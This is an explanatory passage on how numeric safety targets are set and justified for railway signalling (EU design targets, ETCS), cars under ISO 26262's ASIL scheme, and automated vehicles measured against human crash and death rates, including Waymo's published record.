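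For explicit estimates, the method at first contained only one numeric criterion, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) replaced it with two "harmonised design targets":

- A failure that could credibly lead directly to an accident affecting many people, with several deaths, may occur at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹).
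- A failure that could credibly lead directly to an accident affecting very few people, with at least one death, may occur at most once in ten million operating hours (10⁻⁷).

"Directly" means that nothing else has to fail. *Guideline for the application of harmonised design targets (CSM-DT) for technical systems* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the European Union Agency for Railways, explains the classes. A failure that could derail a train at high speed belongs in the first class, and one that opens a single door at the wrong moment belongs in the second. Failures that could injure people but not kill them have no target. The targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, not to purely mechanical parts such as axles. They cover only random failures, so a supplier must also control systematic failures by following a development process of the matching level, SIL 4 for 10⁻⁹ and SIL 2 for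 10⁻⁷.

The Commission published no calculation for either number in the regulation. Jovicic writes that they correspond to the safety levels railways already achieve, which are "similar" to those of civil aviation. Aviation also allows 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failure conditions and 10⁻⁷ for the class below, and Jovicic compares an accident that affects a whole train to the loss of an aircraft. But aviation's 10⁻⁹ came from dividing a total among an assumed hundred failure conditions. Jovicic says that railways are too complex and varied for a criterion covering the whole railway to be possible currently, so the two railway targets are not shares of a total.

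The numbers are supported mainly by the first of the three methods. The law required that railway safety be at least maintained, and checking this took the Commission much longer than it had expected. *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems*, a study of one Swiss and one German case by the consultancy EBP, found that nobody could fully foresee how the proposed criteria would affect safety.

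The targets also support trade by limiting what one country can require before it recognises equipment approved in another. A country can set a stricter national rule only if it needs one to keep its existing level of safety. Otherwise, a supplier who has demonstrated 10⁻⁹ in one country should not have to demonstrate 10⁻¹⁰ in another. This is useful even if 10⁻⁹ is somewhat arbitrary, because a common standard mainly requires everyone to use the same number.

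Because there are only two classes, a failure's permitted rate can fall a hundredfold if it endangers slightly more than a "very small number" of people. Jovicic suggests that this means no more than five people, and probably no more than three. Near that boundary, the drop is difficult to reconcile with the same regulation's rule that risk estimates must be robust enough that minor changes in the assumptions do not lead to significantly different requirements.

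### Dividing the train control limit

ETCS has its own hazard-rate limit, which predates these targets. UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* (2023), written by an association of signalling manufacturers, defines the system's core hazard as exceeding the safe speed or distance it has been given. If the trackside signalling supplies the wrong speed limit, that is a different hazard and does not count towards the ETCS limit.

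The current edition of UNISIG's *Safety Requirements for the Technical Interoperability of ETCS* sets an overall tolerable hazard rate (THR) of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the core hazard. Half is allotted to the equipment on one train, and half to the trackside equipment in the area that the train passes through on a representative one-hour journey. National safety authorities agreed the overall rate, according to UNISIG (2022). It dates from October 2001, when the manufacturers added "the agreed system THR" to their draft, according to the version history in the 2009 edition.

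Messages between track and train complicate this division because equipment at both ends sends, receives and checks them. UNISIG therefore takes a third of each side's allowance and assigns the combined amount to transmission.

| Rates in billionths per hour | Own functions | Transmission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board equipment | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Trackside equipment | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
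| Both | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |

The shares are equal because the two sides have equal limits. The allowance for transmission depends on the error-detecting codes attached to each message. UNISIG assumes that the chance of a corrupted message passing these checks is negligible, and each supplier has to prove that its codes are good enough.

If 10,000 equipped trains each ran 4,000 hours a year with both sides at their limits, the core hazard would occur about once in 12 years. Many of these events would be harmless, such as when a train runs slightly past its limit on an empty line. This rate excludes brake failures, because ETCS only issues the braking command, and mistakes by drivers or signallers that the system is not designed to catch. It also excludes forged radio messages because, as UNISIG puts it, "the rate of malicious attacks cannot be estimated". American nuclear regulators excluded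 sabotage from their goals for the same reason. Encryption protects against forged messages, and the railway has to show that it keeps the keys secret.

The limits are much looser where a driver can compensate. In some modes ETCS can't determine the safe speed and only displays information, so UNISIG treats misleading the driver as a separate hazard. For example, the display is allowed to fail to give a warning at most once in 10,000 hours, and to show a wrong standard text message at most twice in a million hours. These rates come from the European risk criterion for technical systems, adjusted for what else has to go wrong before anyone is hurt.

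### How finely to list the hazards

The German calculation and the European targets both depend on how engineers count hazards, but in opposite directions. The Germans divided a fixed total among the hazards, so a longer list makes each limit stricter. They merged five pairs of closely related hazards, such as showing a wrong speed limit and failing to enforce it. Keeping the pairs separate would have given 18 hazards instead of 13 and made each limit 28 percent lower for the same equipment.

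The European targets give every function the same rate, so a longer list of functions permits more failures in total, as it does in aviation. If a manufacturer divided one door-control function into 20 functions and claimed a rate of 10⁻⁷ for each, the doors could fail dangerously 20 times as often.

The railway agency responds with a rule for where to stop dividing functions. Jovicic tells engineers to apply the target to the lowest-level function whose failure could directly kill someone, and to combine more detailed functions until they reach that level. A sensor whose failure can cause an accident only if something else also fails therefore has no target of its own. The rule addresses artificial splitting, but it doesn't limit how many real functions a train may have.

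UNISIG avoids the problem by setting a single limit on the combined rate of events. A supplier of on-board equipment must show that about 60 listed events, from errors in measuring speed to faults in the driver's display, have a combined rate below 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Adding an event to the list doesn't change this limit.

The German experience suggests another remedy. The supplier found that a few causes accounted for much of several hazards, so dividing the tolerable risk equally among the hazards had counted those causes repeatedly. Correcting for this, and for actual operating conditions and the chance that a hazard leads to an accident, could relax the requirements by a factor of up to ten. The railway concluded that the total tolerable risk was the value that mattered and that its distribution among the hazards could change with the design.

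### Uniform rates and local traffic

A rate per operating hour does not account for how many people are exposed. In the level-crossing example, the equipment runs all year whether ten cars an hour use the road or 500. If it fails for an hour and each driver who crosses has a 1 in 250 chance of being killed, the expected number of deaths is 0.04 on the quiet road and 2 on the busy one. Each regular user faces the same risk per trip, but the societal risk differs by a factor of 50.

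The agency responds that the targets are optional and that they limit the design of a device rather than measure the safety of a line or a country. A railway may use a looser target if it can show that the existing level of safety will be maintained, or if a barrier outside the device, such as a second system or an operating procedure, prevents the accident. It may also use the 10⁻⁷ class for a failure that exposes many people if several deaths are not credible because speeds are low or traffic is light. It has to record the reasons and have an independent assessor check them.

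For ETCS, UNISIG allows the same flexibility for trackside equipment but not for on-board equipment. A train may run on a quiet branch line one day and a busy main line the next, possibly in another country, so its on-board equipment must always meet the full requirement. Trackside equipment stays in one place, so a railway may accept a higher hazard rate for it if the railway's own risk assessment supports this and the change places no extra demands on other equipment.

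These exceptions make it easier to relax the rate on a quiet line than to tighten it on a busy one. A country can impose a stricter target only to preserve its existing level of safety, so heavy traffic alone is not enough. The railway with the busy crossing can still add barriers or build a bridge, but it would have to justify the expense with its own risk estimate, since equipment at the standard rate would already comply.

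## Cars: integrity levels from severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, engineers rate a possible failure on severity, exposure and controllability, then look up an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in a table. The level mainly determines how carefully the manufacturer must develop the system, and the higher levels also carry a numeric target for the hardware. Car makers usually don't calculate a tolerable rate for each hazard, as a European railway does before its supplier designs the equipment.

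The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 26262 in 2011 and revised it in 2018. It adapts IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SILs used in process plants. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), the guidelines to the standard, explains why cars needed their own scheme. A plant can have a separate protection system, but a car's safety depends on its ordinary controls, such as the brakes and steering. A failure in a car also often hurts nobody, because it may happen where it does no harm or the people involved may be able to avoid an accident.

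### The three scales

Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation to define what ISO calls a hazardous event, such as losing steering assistance in a sharp bend. They rate the event as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, giving it a class for severity (S), exposure to the situation (E) and controllability (C).

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
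| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99 percent of people can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90 percent can |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90 percent can |
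| 4 | (no such class) | Almost every drive | (no such class) |

Engineers can also measure exposure as a share of driving time. E2 is then less than 1 percent, E3 is 1 to 10 percent and E4 is more than 10 percent. Controllability takes into account anyone who could prevent the harm, including other road users.

Engineers can base some of their estimates on published guidance and expert judgement. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), the German car industry's association publishes a catalogue of exposure classes for common situations, and experienced test drivers may judge controllability. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), guidance from the engineering society SAE, gives example results for systems that control a vehicle's motion.

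### From classes to levels

The three classes determine the level. Each cell below gives the results for C1, C2 and C3, in that order.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E1** | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| **E2** | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| **E3** | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| **E4** | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

ASIL D is the strictest level. QM (quality management) means that the manufacturer's normal quality procedures are enough. Half of the 36 combinations are QM, and only one is ASIL D.

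The table follows from adding the class numbers. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), a sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C, and 10, the maximum, gives D. Any sum below 7 is QM. Lowering any class by one therefore lowers the level by one. An event in class 0 on any scale needs no ASIL.

### Adding instead of multiplying

This addition approximates a multiplication. If a failure does harm only when it coincides with a particular situation and the people involved cannot avoid the harm, then:

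**rate of harm = failure rate × share of driving time in the situation × share of people who cannot avoid the harm**

In Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, Hobbs and Lee write that ISO describes neighbouring classes of exposure, and of controllability, as an order of magnitude apart. They infer from ISO's examples that this means a factor of ten. The class numbers then behave like logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. A failure is about ten times less likely to coincide with an E3 situation than with an E4 one, so it could happen ten times as often for the same rate of harm.

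ISO's guidelines say only that the three parameters are related to the probabilities of a failure leading to an accident. ISO doesn't present the table as a calculation. *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on automated driving, describes the standard's treatment of risk as implicit.

The approximation can put two failures in the wrong order because each class is so wide. Suppose either of two failures could kill someone:

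- One matters during 9 percent of driving time, and 9 percent of drivers could not avoid the harm. About 8 in 1,000 such failures would cause a death. The classes are S3, E3 and C2, which give ASIL B.
- The other matters during 11 percent of driving time, and 1.1 percent of drivers could not avoid the harm. About 1 in 1,000 would cause a death. The classes are S3, E4 and C2, which give ASIL C.

The scheme thus requires more care for the failure that is about seven times less likely to kill. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this risk inversion. Krisper also objects that addition is not defined for ordinal classes, whose numbers only give their order. That objection is strongest for severity, because ISO's order-of-magnitude steps apply only to exposure and controllability. In the table, one step of severity still offsets a tenfold change in exposure,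 as if one fatal injury were equivalent to ten severe ones. S3 is also the highest severity class, so a crash that kills a busload of people gets the same severity rating as one that kills a single person.

Exposure can be rated by how often a situation occurs or by how much driving time it takes up, and the two definitions can disagree. A driver who reverses out of a parking space on almost every trip has an exposure of E4 by frequency. If reversing takes 15 seconds of a 30-minute drive, it takes up less than 1 percent of driving time, which is E2 by duration. The ASIL would differ by two levels. Frequency suits failures that are already present when the situation arises, while duration suits failures that could occur at any moment. Krisper considers both definitions reasonable but warns that switching between them can change the class entirely.

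Multiplying averages also gives the wrong result when exposure and controllability are correlated. Suppose half of all drivers live in a snowy region, spend 18 percent of their driving time on snow and have a 2 percent chance of losing control after a failure. For the other half, the two figures are reversed. Both averages are 10 percent, and their product is 1 percent. The true figure is 0.36 percent, because the drivers who spend the most time on snow are the best at handling it. If the most exposed drivers were the least able to keep control, the product would be too low.

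### Full braking on a motorway

A fault that fully applies a car's brakes at 120 km/h with another car behind could cause a fatal collision, so the severity is S3. If the average driver spends more than 10 percent of driving time on fast roads with traffic behind, the exposure is E4.

Controllability depends mostly on the driver of the car behind. If both cars brake equally hard, that driver avoids a collision as long as the gap between the cars, in seconds, is longer than the driver's reaction time. If 12 percent of drivers follow too closely to avoid a collision, fewer than 90 percent can avoid harm, so the class is C3 and the result is ASIL D. If 8 percent do, the class is C2 and the result is ASIL C.

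A survey of a different road, or a different assumption about reaction times, could easily explain the difference between 8 and 12 percent. Krisper says that dropping from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, so a manufacturer has a good reason to prefer the lower estimate. Exposure can be disputed in the same way. If an analyst decides that only 8 percent of driving time counts, because the car behind has to be fairly close, the exposure falls to E3. With both classes lowered, the event is ASIL B.

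### The hardware targets

Engineers assign the ASIL to a safety goal, which here would be to prevent unintended full braking. The hardware part of the standard (ISO, 2018) limits how often random hardware failures may violate each goal. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) lists which limits are compulsory. The last column applies each limit to a million cars driven 400 hours a year each, or 400 million hours a year.

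| Level | Violations of the goal per hour | Status | Violations a year in a million cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ | Required | 4 |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ | Required | 40 |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ | Recommended | 40 |
| A | No target | None | No limit |

Only the targets for D and C differ by the factor of ten that the arithmetic of the classes implies. If every level followed that pattern, B would have a target of 10⁻⁶ and A would have 10⁻⁵.

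ISO gives no calculation for the figures in this part of the standard. They match two of the boundaries between SILs in IEC 61508, so the committee may have taken them from there. Ladkin traced the SIL figures to aviation regulations, and if he is right, the car targets may come from aviation by way of IEC 61508.

Instead of using these numbers, a manufacturer may take its target from field data on a similar, well-trusted design, or from an analysis of such a design. ISO expects manufacturers to use the table mainly when they have no other source. It says that targets from any of these sources "do not have an absolute significance" and are useful for comparing a new design with existing ones. ISO considers a risk sufficiently low if it is comparable to that of products "already in use and known to be safe", which is the same reasoning as the railways' "at least as good" method.

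The targets also depend on where the failure rates come from. Engineers often take component failure rates from handbooks, which ISO considers conservative, so a design that just meets the target on handbook data should fail less often in practice than the target allows. The same target would be easier to meet with field data, and ISO says it can be adapted to prevent this.

### What the targets permit

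Only some of the four violations a year in a million cars would cause crashes. For the braking fault, suppose that 30 percent of driving takes place on fast roads with traffic behind. If 12 percent of the drivers behind cannot stop in time, the safety goal is rated ASIL D, and four violations a year lead to about one collision in seven years. If 8 percent cannot stop in time, the goal is rated ASIL C, and 40 violations a year lead to about one collision a year. The targets therefore allow nearly seven times as many collisions in the case where drivers are more likely to stop in time.

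The number of cars matters more than the strictness of the target. A million cars driven 400 hours each run for about five times as many hours as Boeing counted for all large Western-built jets in 2025. If both failure rates were at their limits, one ASIL D safety goal would be violated across those cars about 50 times as often as one catastrophic failure condition would occur across the jets, although each car failure would endanger far fewer people.

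Like the aviation limit, the target applies to each goal separately, so a million cars with 30 ASIL D goals each, all exactly at the limit, would be allowed a total of 120 violations a year. ISO also lets a manufacturer give the full 10⁻⁸ to each of up to ten systems that could violate the same goal. This prevents an older steering or engine system from failing its target just because a new driver-assistance feature uses it, but it raises the permitted total for that goal to as much as 10⁻⁷.

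The rate is an average over the car's operating life, so if parts wear out, old cars can exceed the target while the average still meets it. Kleyner and Knoell (2018), in *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)*, note that reliability engineers had not commonly used this measure.

### Meeting a target with a safety mechanism

*In Compliance* works through the example of an electric power steering system. A chip that drives the steering motor can fail in a way that steers the car without the driver's input. The estimated rate is 28 failures per billion hours, nearly three times the ASIL D target of 10. The designers add a check that cuts the power if the motor current looks wrong, and estimate that it catches 90 percent of these failures. The remaining 2.8 per billion hours are within the target. The other 25.2 are dangerous only if the check has already broken.

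The 90 percent comes from reference values in the standard, not from a test of this system. If the check caught only 60 percent, 11.2 failures per billion hours would go undetected and the design would miss the target.

Engineers also need to know how long a broken check might go unnoticed or unrepaired. ISO suggests assuming 20 more trips after an amber warning light and one after a red light. If the driver gets no warning, the fault may last for the rest of the car's life.

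ISO limits dangerous single faults, whereas aviation regulators ban any that could cause a catastrophic failure. For ASIL D, ISO generally asks that faults able to violate the safety goal on their own make up no more than 1 percent of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware. The figure is 3 percent for C and 10 percent for B. A manufacturer may again use a trusted earlier design as its reference. For C and D, the manufacturer must also argue that any such fault in an individual part is sufficiently improbable.

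All these numbers cover only random failures of electrical and electronic hardware. In Compliance warns that analysts who focus on the calculation may overlook systematic failures, such as software mistakes. To prevent systematic failures, ISO relies on a development process that becomes more demanding as the level rises. For example, it highly recommends that engineers inject faults when testing ASIL D software, but only recommends this for the lower levels.

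### How far analysts disagree

*Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) tested whether experts given the same event would assign the same level. The 12 participants worked in automotive safety or systems engineering, and eight had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. In three groups of four, they rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. The pod ran into a pedestrian or cyclist in one event and braked unintentionally in the other.

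In the first round, the three groups rated the collision A, B and C, and the braking QM, A and B. After the organisers mixed the groups and repeated the exercise, two groups rated the collision C and the third rated it QM. The groups therefore disagreed about whether the same event required the standard's second-strictest treatment or no special treatment at all.

Khastgir and colleagues then gave the groups rules for assigning severity and controllability classes according to speed, distance and type of obstacle. In the next round, the three groups again gave three different levels for each event. After another reshuffle, all three rated the braking ASIL A, but they still disagreed about the collision. The agreement on braking was partly accidental. One group rated its severity a class higher than the others did, and since ASIL A always requires a sum of 7, that group must have rated exposure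 or controllability lower. The organisers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability.

The experiment probably overstates the disagreement in ordinary car projects. The standard was written for cars with drivers, each round lasted only 25 minutes, and some participants said they needed more information. There were only three groups, and their members had heard each other's arguments in earlier rounds. But Khastgir and colleagues say that the industry always leans towards lower levels to save money. That pressure was absent from the workshop and can itself make ratings inconsistent.

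### Ranking effort

Defenders of the scheme usually argue that an ASIL should not be read as a forecast of deaths. According to ISO's guidelines, the scheme is mainly concerned with preventing systematic failures, and Hobbs and Lee argue that ASILs do not themselves set dependability requirements. On this view, the classes only have to direct more effort to the more dangerous failures, so a tenfold error in an estimate matters little if the failures are still ranked in the right order.

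This answers the objection that 10⁻⁸ was never derived from a tolerable number of deaths, but it deals less well with the workshop results, because the groups disagreed about the order too. In the second round, two groups ranked the collision above the unintended braking, while the third reversed that order, rating the collision QM and the braking A. With so few groups, one reversal doesn't show how common the problem is, but a method for ranking effort should at least put running into a pedestrian above stopping unexpectedly at 25 km/h.

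Khastgir and colleagues considered having a second team check each analysis, but thought it would take too much time and staff for the car industry. Reusing earlier ratings would take less work. *Unique Methodology to Cluster and Reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"* (2026) proposes this because manufacturers that assess each system separately can end up analysing the same function several times. Reuse would make the levels more consistent across a company's cars, but it would also copy any mistaken class into every system that shares the function.

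## Automated driving: targets from human crash rates

ISO 26262 deals with cars whose electronics fail or whose software contains mistakes. A self-driving car can also crash while every part works as designed, for example because its software misjudges where a cyclist is heading. Much of that software consists of neural networks trained on recorded examples, and no handbook lists failure rates for them. A numeric target is still possible because people already drive and governments count the resulting deaths. A manufacturer also specifies the roads, speeds and weather in which its system may drive (the operational design domain), and can compare the system with human drivers in the same conditions.

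### The human death rate per hour

Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the federal road safety agency NHTSA in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. Potter reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but the rate for the first half of 2025 was also below that year's average.

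Most of the proposed targets are per hour, so the rate has to be multiplied by an average speed. At 30 miles per hour:

**1.10 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile × 30 miles per hour = 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour**

That is one death in about three million hours of driving. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour instead would lower the rate to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, although the number of deaths would be the same. The figure counts everyone killed, including pedestrians, and averages over drunk and sober drivers, old and new cars, and motorways and city streets.

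Comparing one company's fleet with national figures also requires counting the same thing in both. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, points out that in 2022 there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles nationally but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that compared its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

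### Mobileye's factor of a thousand

The best-known target comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human death rate at 10⁻⁶ per hour. They thought it reasonable to assume that society would accept machine drivers only if the rate fell by a factor of a thousand:

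**10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour**

At the 30 miles per hour Mobileye assumes, the starting figure of 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles, three times the current American rate. The factor of a thousand has less support. Mobileye says in a footnote that the estimate was inspired by the death rate from airbags and by aviation standards, and describes 10⁻⁹ as the probability that a wing will fall off in mid-air. In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, but Mobileye applied it to all the deaths that a car's unsafe decisions might cause.

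The human rate also includes deaths in all crashes, regardless of fault, whereas Mobileye's target covers only crashes that the automated car causes. Even a car that never made a mistake would sometimes be hit by someone else, so meeting the target would not make deaths a thousand times rarer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the target mainly to argue against proving safety by test driving. A billion hours at 30 miles per hour is 30 billion miles, and they thought the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They instead proposed formal driving rules, such as how much distance to keep. A car that followed the rules would provably never cause a crash if it perceived its surroundings correctly, so only its perception would need statistical testing.

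They relied on redundancy for that. If two sensing systems each make a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 32,000, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A test of roughly 100,000 hours could then be enough. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) reports experiments in which neural networks trained separately for the same task still tended to make mistakes on the same inputs. The common-cause problem therefore recurs in the parts of the car that the proof doesn't cover.

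### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, published in 2022 as a companion to ISO 26262, covers harm from a system that has not broken down but isn't good enough for the situation. It sets no number, so the manufacturer chooses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of deaths, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours the car must drive without making a particular mistake. The criterion can come from methods used in other industries, including the railways' "at least as good" rule, or from a "positive risk balance", meaning less harm overall than human drivers cause.

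To get from a rate of deaths to a rate of mistakes, engineers divide by the chance that a mistake kills someone. Suppose a company tolerates one death per billion hours from unnecessary hard braking. Another car is close behind 20 percent of the time, its driver fails to stop in 10 percent of those cases, and 1 collision in 200 is fatal:

**10⁻⁹ / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.005) = 10⁻⁵ per hour**

The car is therefore allowed to brake unnecessarily once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a test fleet can check. This uses the general formula again, and it helps because it replaces a very rare event with a much more common one. The result depends on the three probabilities being right, including in situations that nobody has recorded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted a similar shortcut, counting how often a safety driver has to intervene, because they expected that near-accidents would not reliably predict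 accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

### Europe's one in ten million

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for fully automated vehicles. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, and appears in a footnote as an indicative value that "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, but must take into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the technology, where such information is available. They may use another measure if they can show that the risk is no higher than in comparable manually driven services.

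The Commission does not show how it calculated the figure. According to guidance from its research centre, the JRC, the figure was extrapolated from aggregated accident data and does not account for careful drivers or better technology, two of the three things the regulation tells manufacturers to consider.

| Deaths per hour | Origin | Deaths a year if all American driving had this rate |
|---|---|---|
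| 10⁻⁶ | Mobileye's figure for human drivers | 111,000 |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | American record for 2025, at 30 miles per hour | 36,640 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Indicative EU criterion | 11,100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Mobileye's target | 111 |

The EU figure is stricter per kilometre for faster vehicles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* uses a human rate of about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. A car that averages 100 km/h and just meets the EU criterion would cause one death per billion kilometres, a quarter of the human rate. A shuttle averaging 15 km/h would cause one per 150 million kilometres, which is worse than the human rate. The comparison with similar services is supposed to catch such cases, but the manufacturer chooses the comparison. The ETSC, a European road safety organisation, objected to this and wanted the authorities to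 set the acceptable level.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated parking but left the footnote unchanged. Until then, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. The Commission lifted that cap first for vehicles that park themselves. If 1,500 vehicles each ran 4,000 hours a year and just met the criterion, they would cause about one death every 20 months, so a year without a death would be weak evidence that the manufacturer had met it.

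### "Competent and careful" in UN and British rules

Newer rules state the safety target in words instead of as a number. The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July to object, and it fails if more than a fifth of them do, according to a United Nations notification (2026).

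The regulation's general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said that the March draft of a parallel text, for countries with a different approval system, "does not set objective and quantitative performance requirements". The draft also required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which taken literally is a limit of zero. In practice, manufacturers will submit a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and report on how their vehicles perform in service. Under proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it interprets "competent and careful".

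Vehicles may not rely on systems that modify themselves by learning as they drive, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. This restriction helps keep the manufacturer's test evidence relevant, because a system that kept learning on the road could come to behave differently from the version tested.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words, calling for safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government asked whether to require more than equivalence. Its June 2026 consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes the minimum, equivalence, along with ten principles that mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament in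 2027.

The government considered a numeric standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon. Crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle, so they can't inform it.

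Crash rates are measured for average drivers but not for careful and competent ones, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing a crash-rate comparison with attentive drivers. Regulators have therefore chosen a stricter standard than the average driver, but one with no measured crash rate from which to derive a numeric target. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete test that would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

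### The miles needed to show a death rate

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

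The 275 million miles is about three times the average distance between deaths. At 30 miles per hour, the same multiple gives 900 million miles for the EU criterion and 90 billion for Mobileye's target. Mobileye's figure of 30 billion miles is too low to show that a car meets the target, because a car exactly at the limit would have more than a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a death.

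### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly RAND's first figure. It counts its crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table's first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

| Crashes involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
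|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, but did not adjust the rates for more serious outcomes, which probably favours the human drivers. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it must report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes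 the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be due to chance. A fleet with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so if the benchmark is right, the reduction is probably between 85 and 99 percent.

This comparison doesn't separate deaths from serious injuries. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Between none and all three of Waymo's serious crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the fleet would almost exactly meet RAND's test, but if all three were, it would look no better than the national average. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads. It would be surprising if serious injuries fell by 95 percent and deaths hardly at all, but the published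 comparison doesn't rule it out. Even with no deaths, the distance is less than a third of what the EU criterion would need and 0.3 percent of what Mobileye's would.

Before releasing new software, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It treats these crash results only as a later check. The results also combine miles driven over several years while the software was changing, so they describe the service's history better than they describe any single version.

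### Whether safer on average is enough

If the Waymo results hold for deaths too, its cars are much safer than the average driver. Koopman, who called aviation's 10⁻⁹ a legacy number, has long argued that being safer than the average driver is not enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), he and the law professor William Widen treat it as one of several conditions.

His first concern is that automation can shift risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 and 30. Total deaths would fall by 30 percent, but deaths would rise by 50 percent among pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars. This would count as a success under a single limit on deaths per hour. The harm could also be concentrated among people whom the cameras recognise less reliably, such as children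 or wheelchair users. Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists as groups, but they don't cover other manufacturers or smaller groups. Under the British draft, manufacturers are to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

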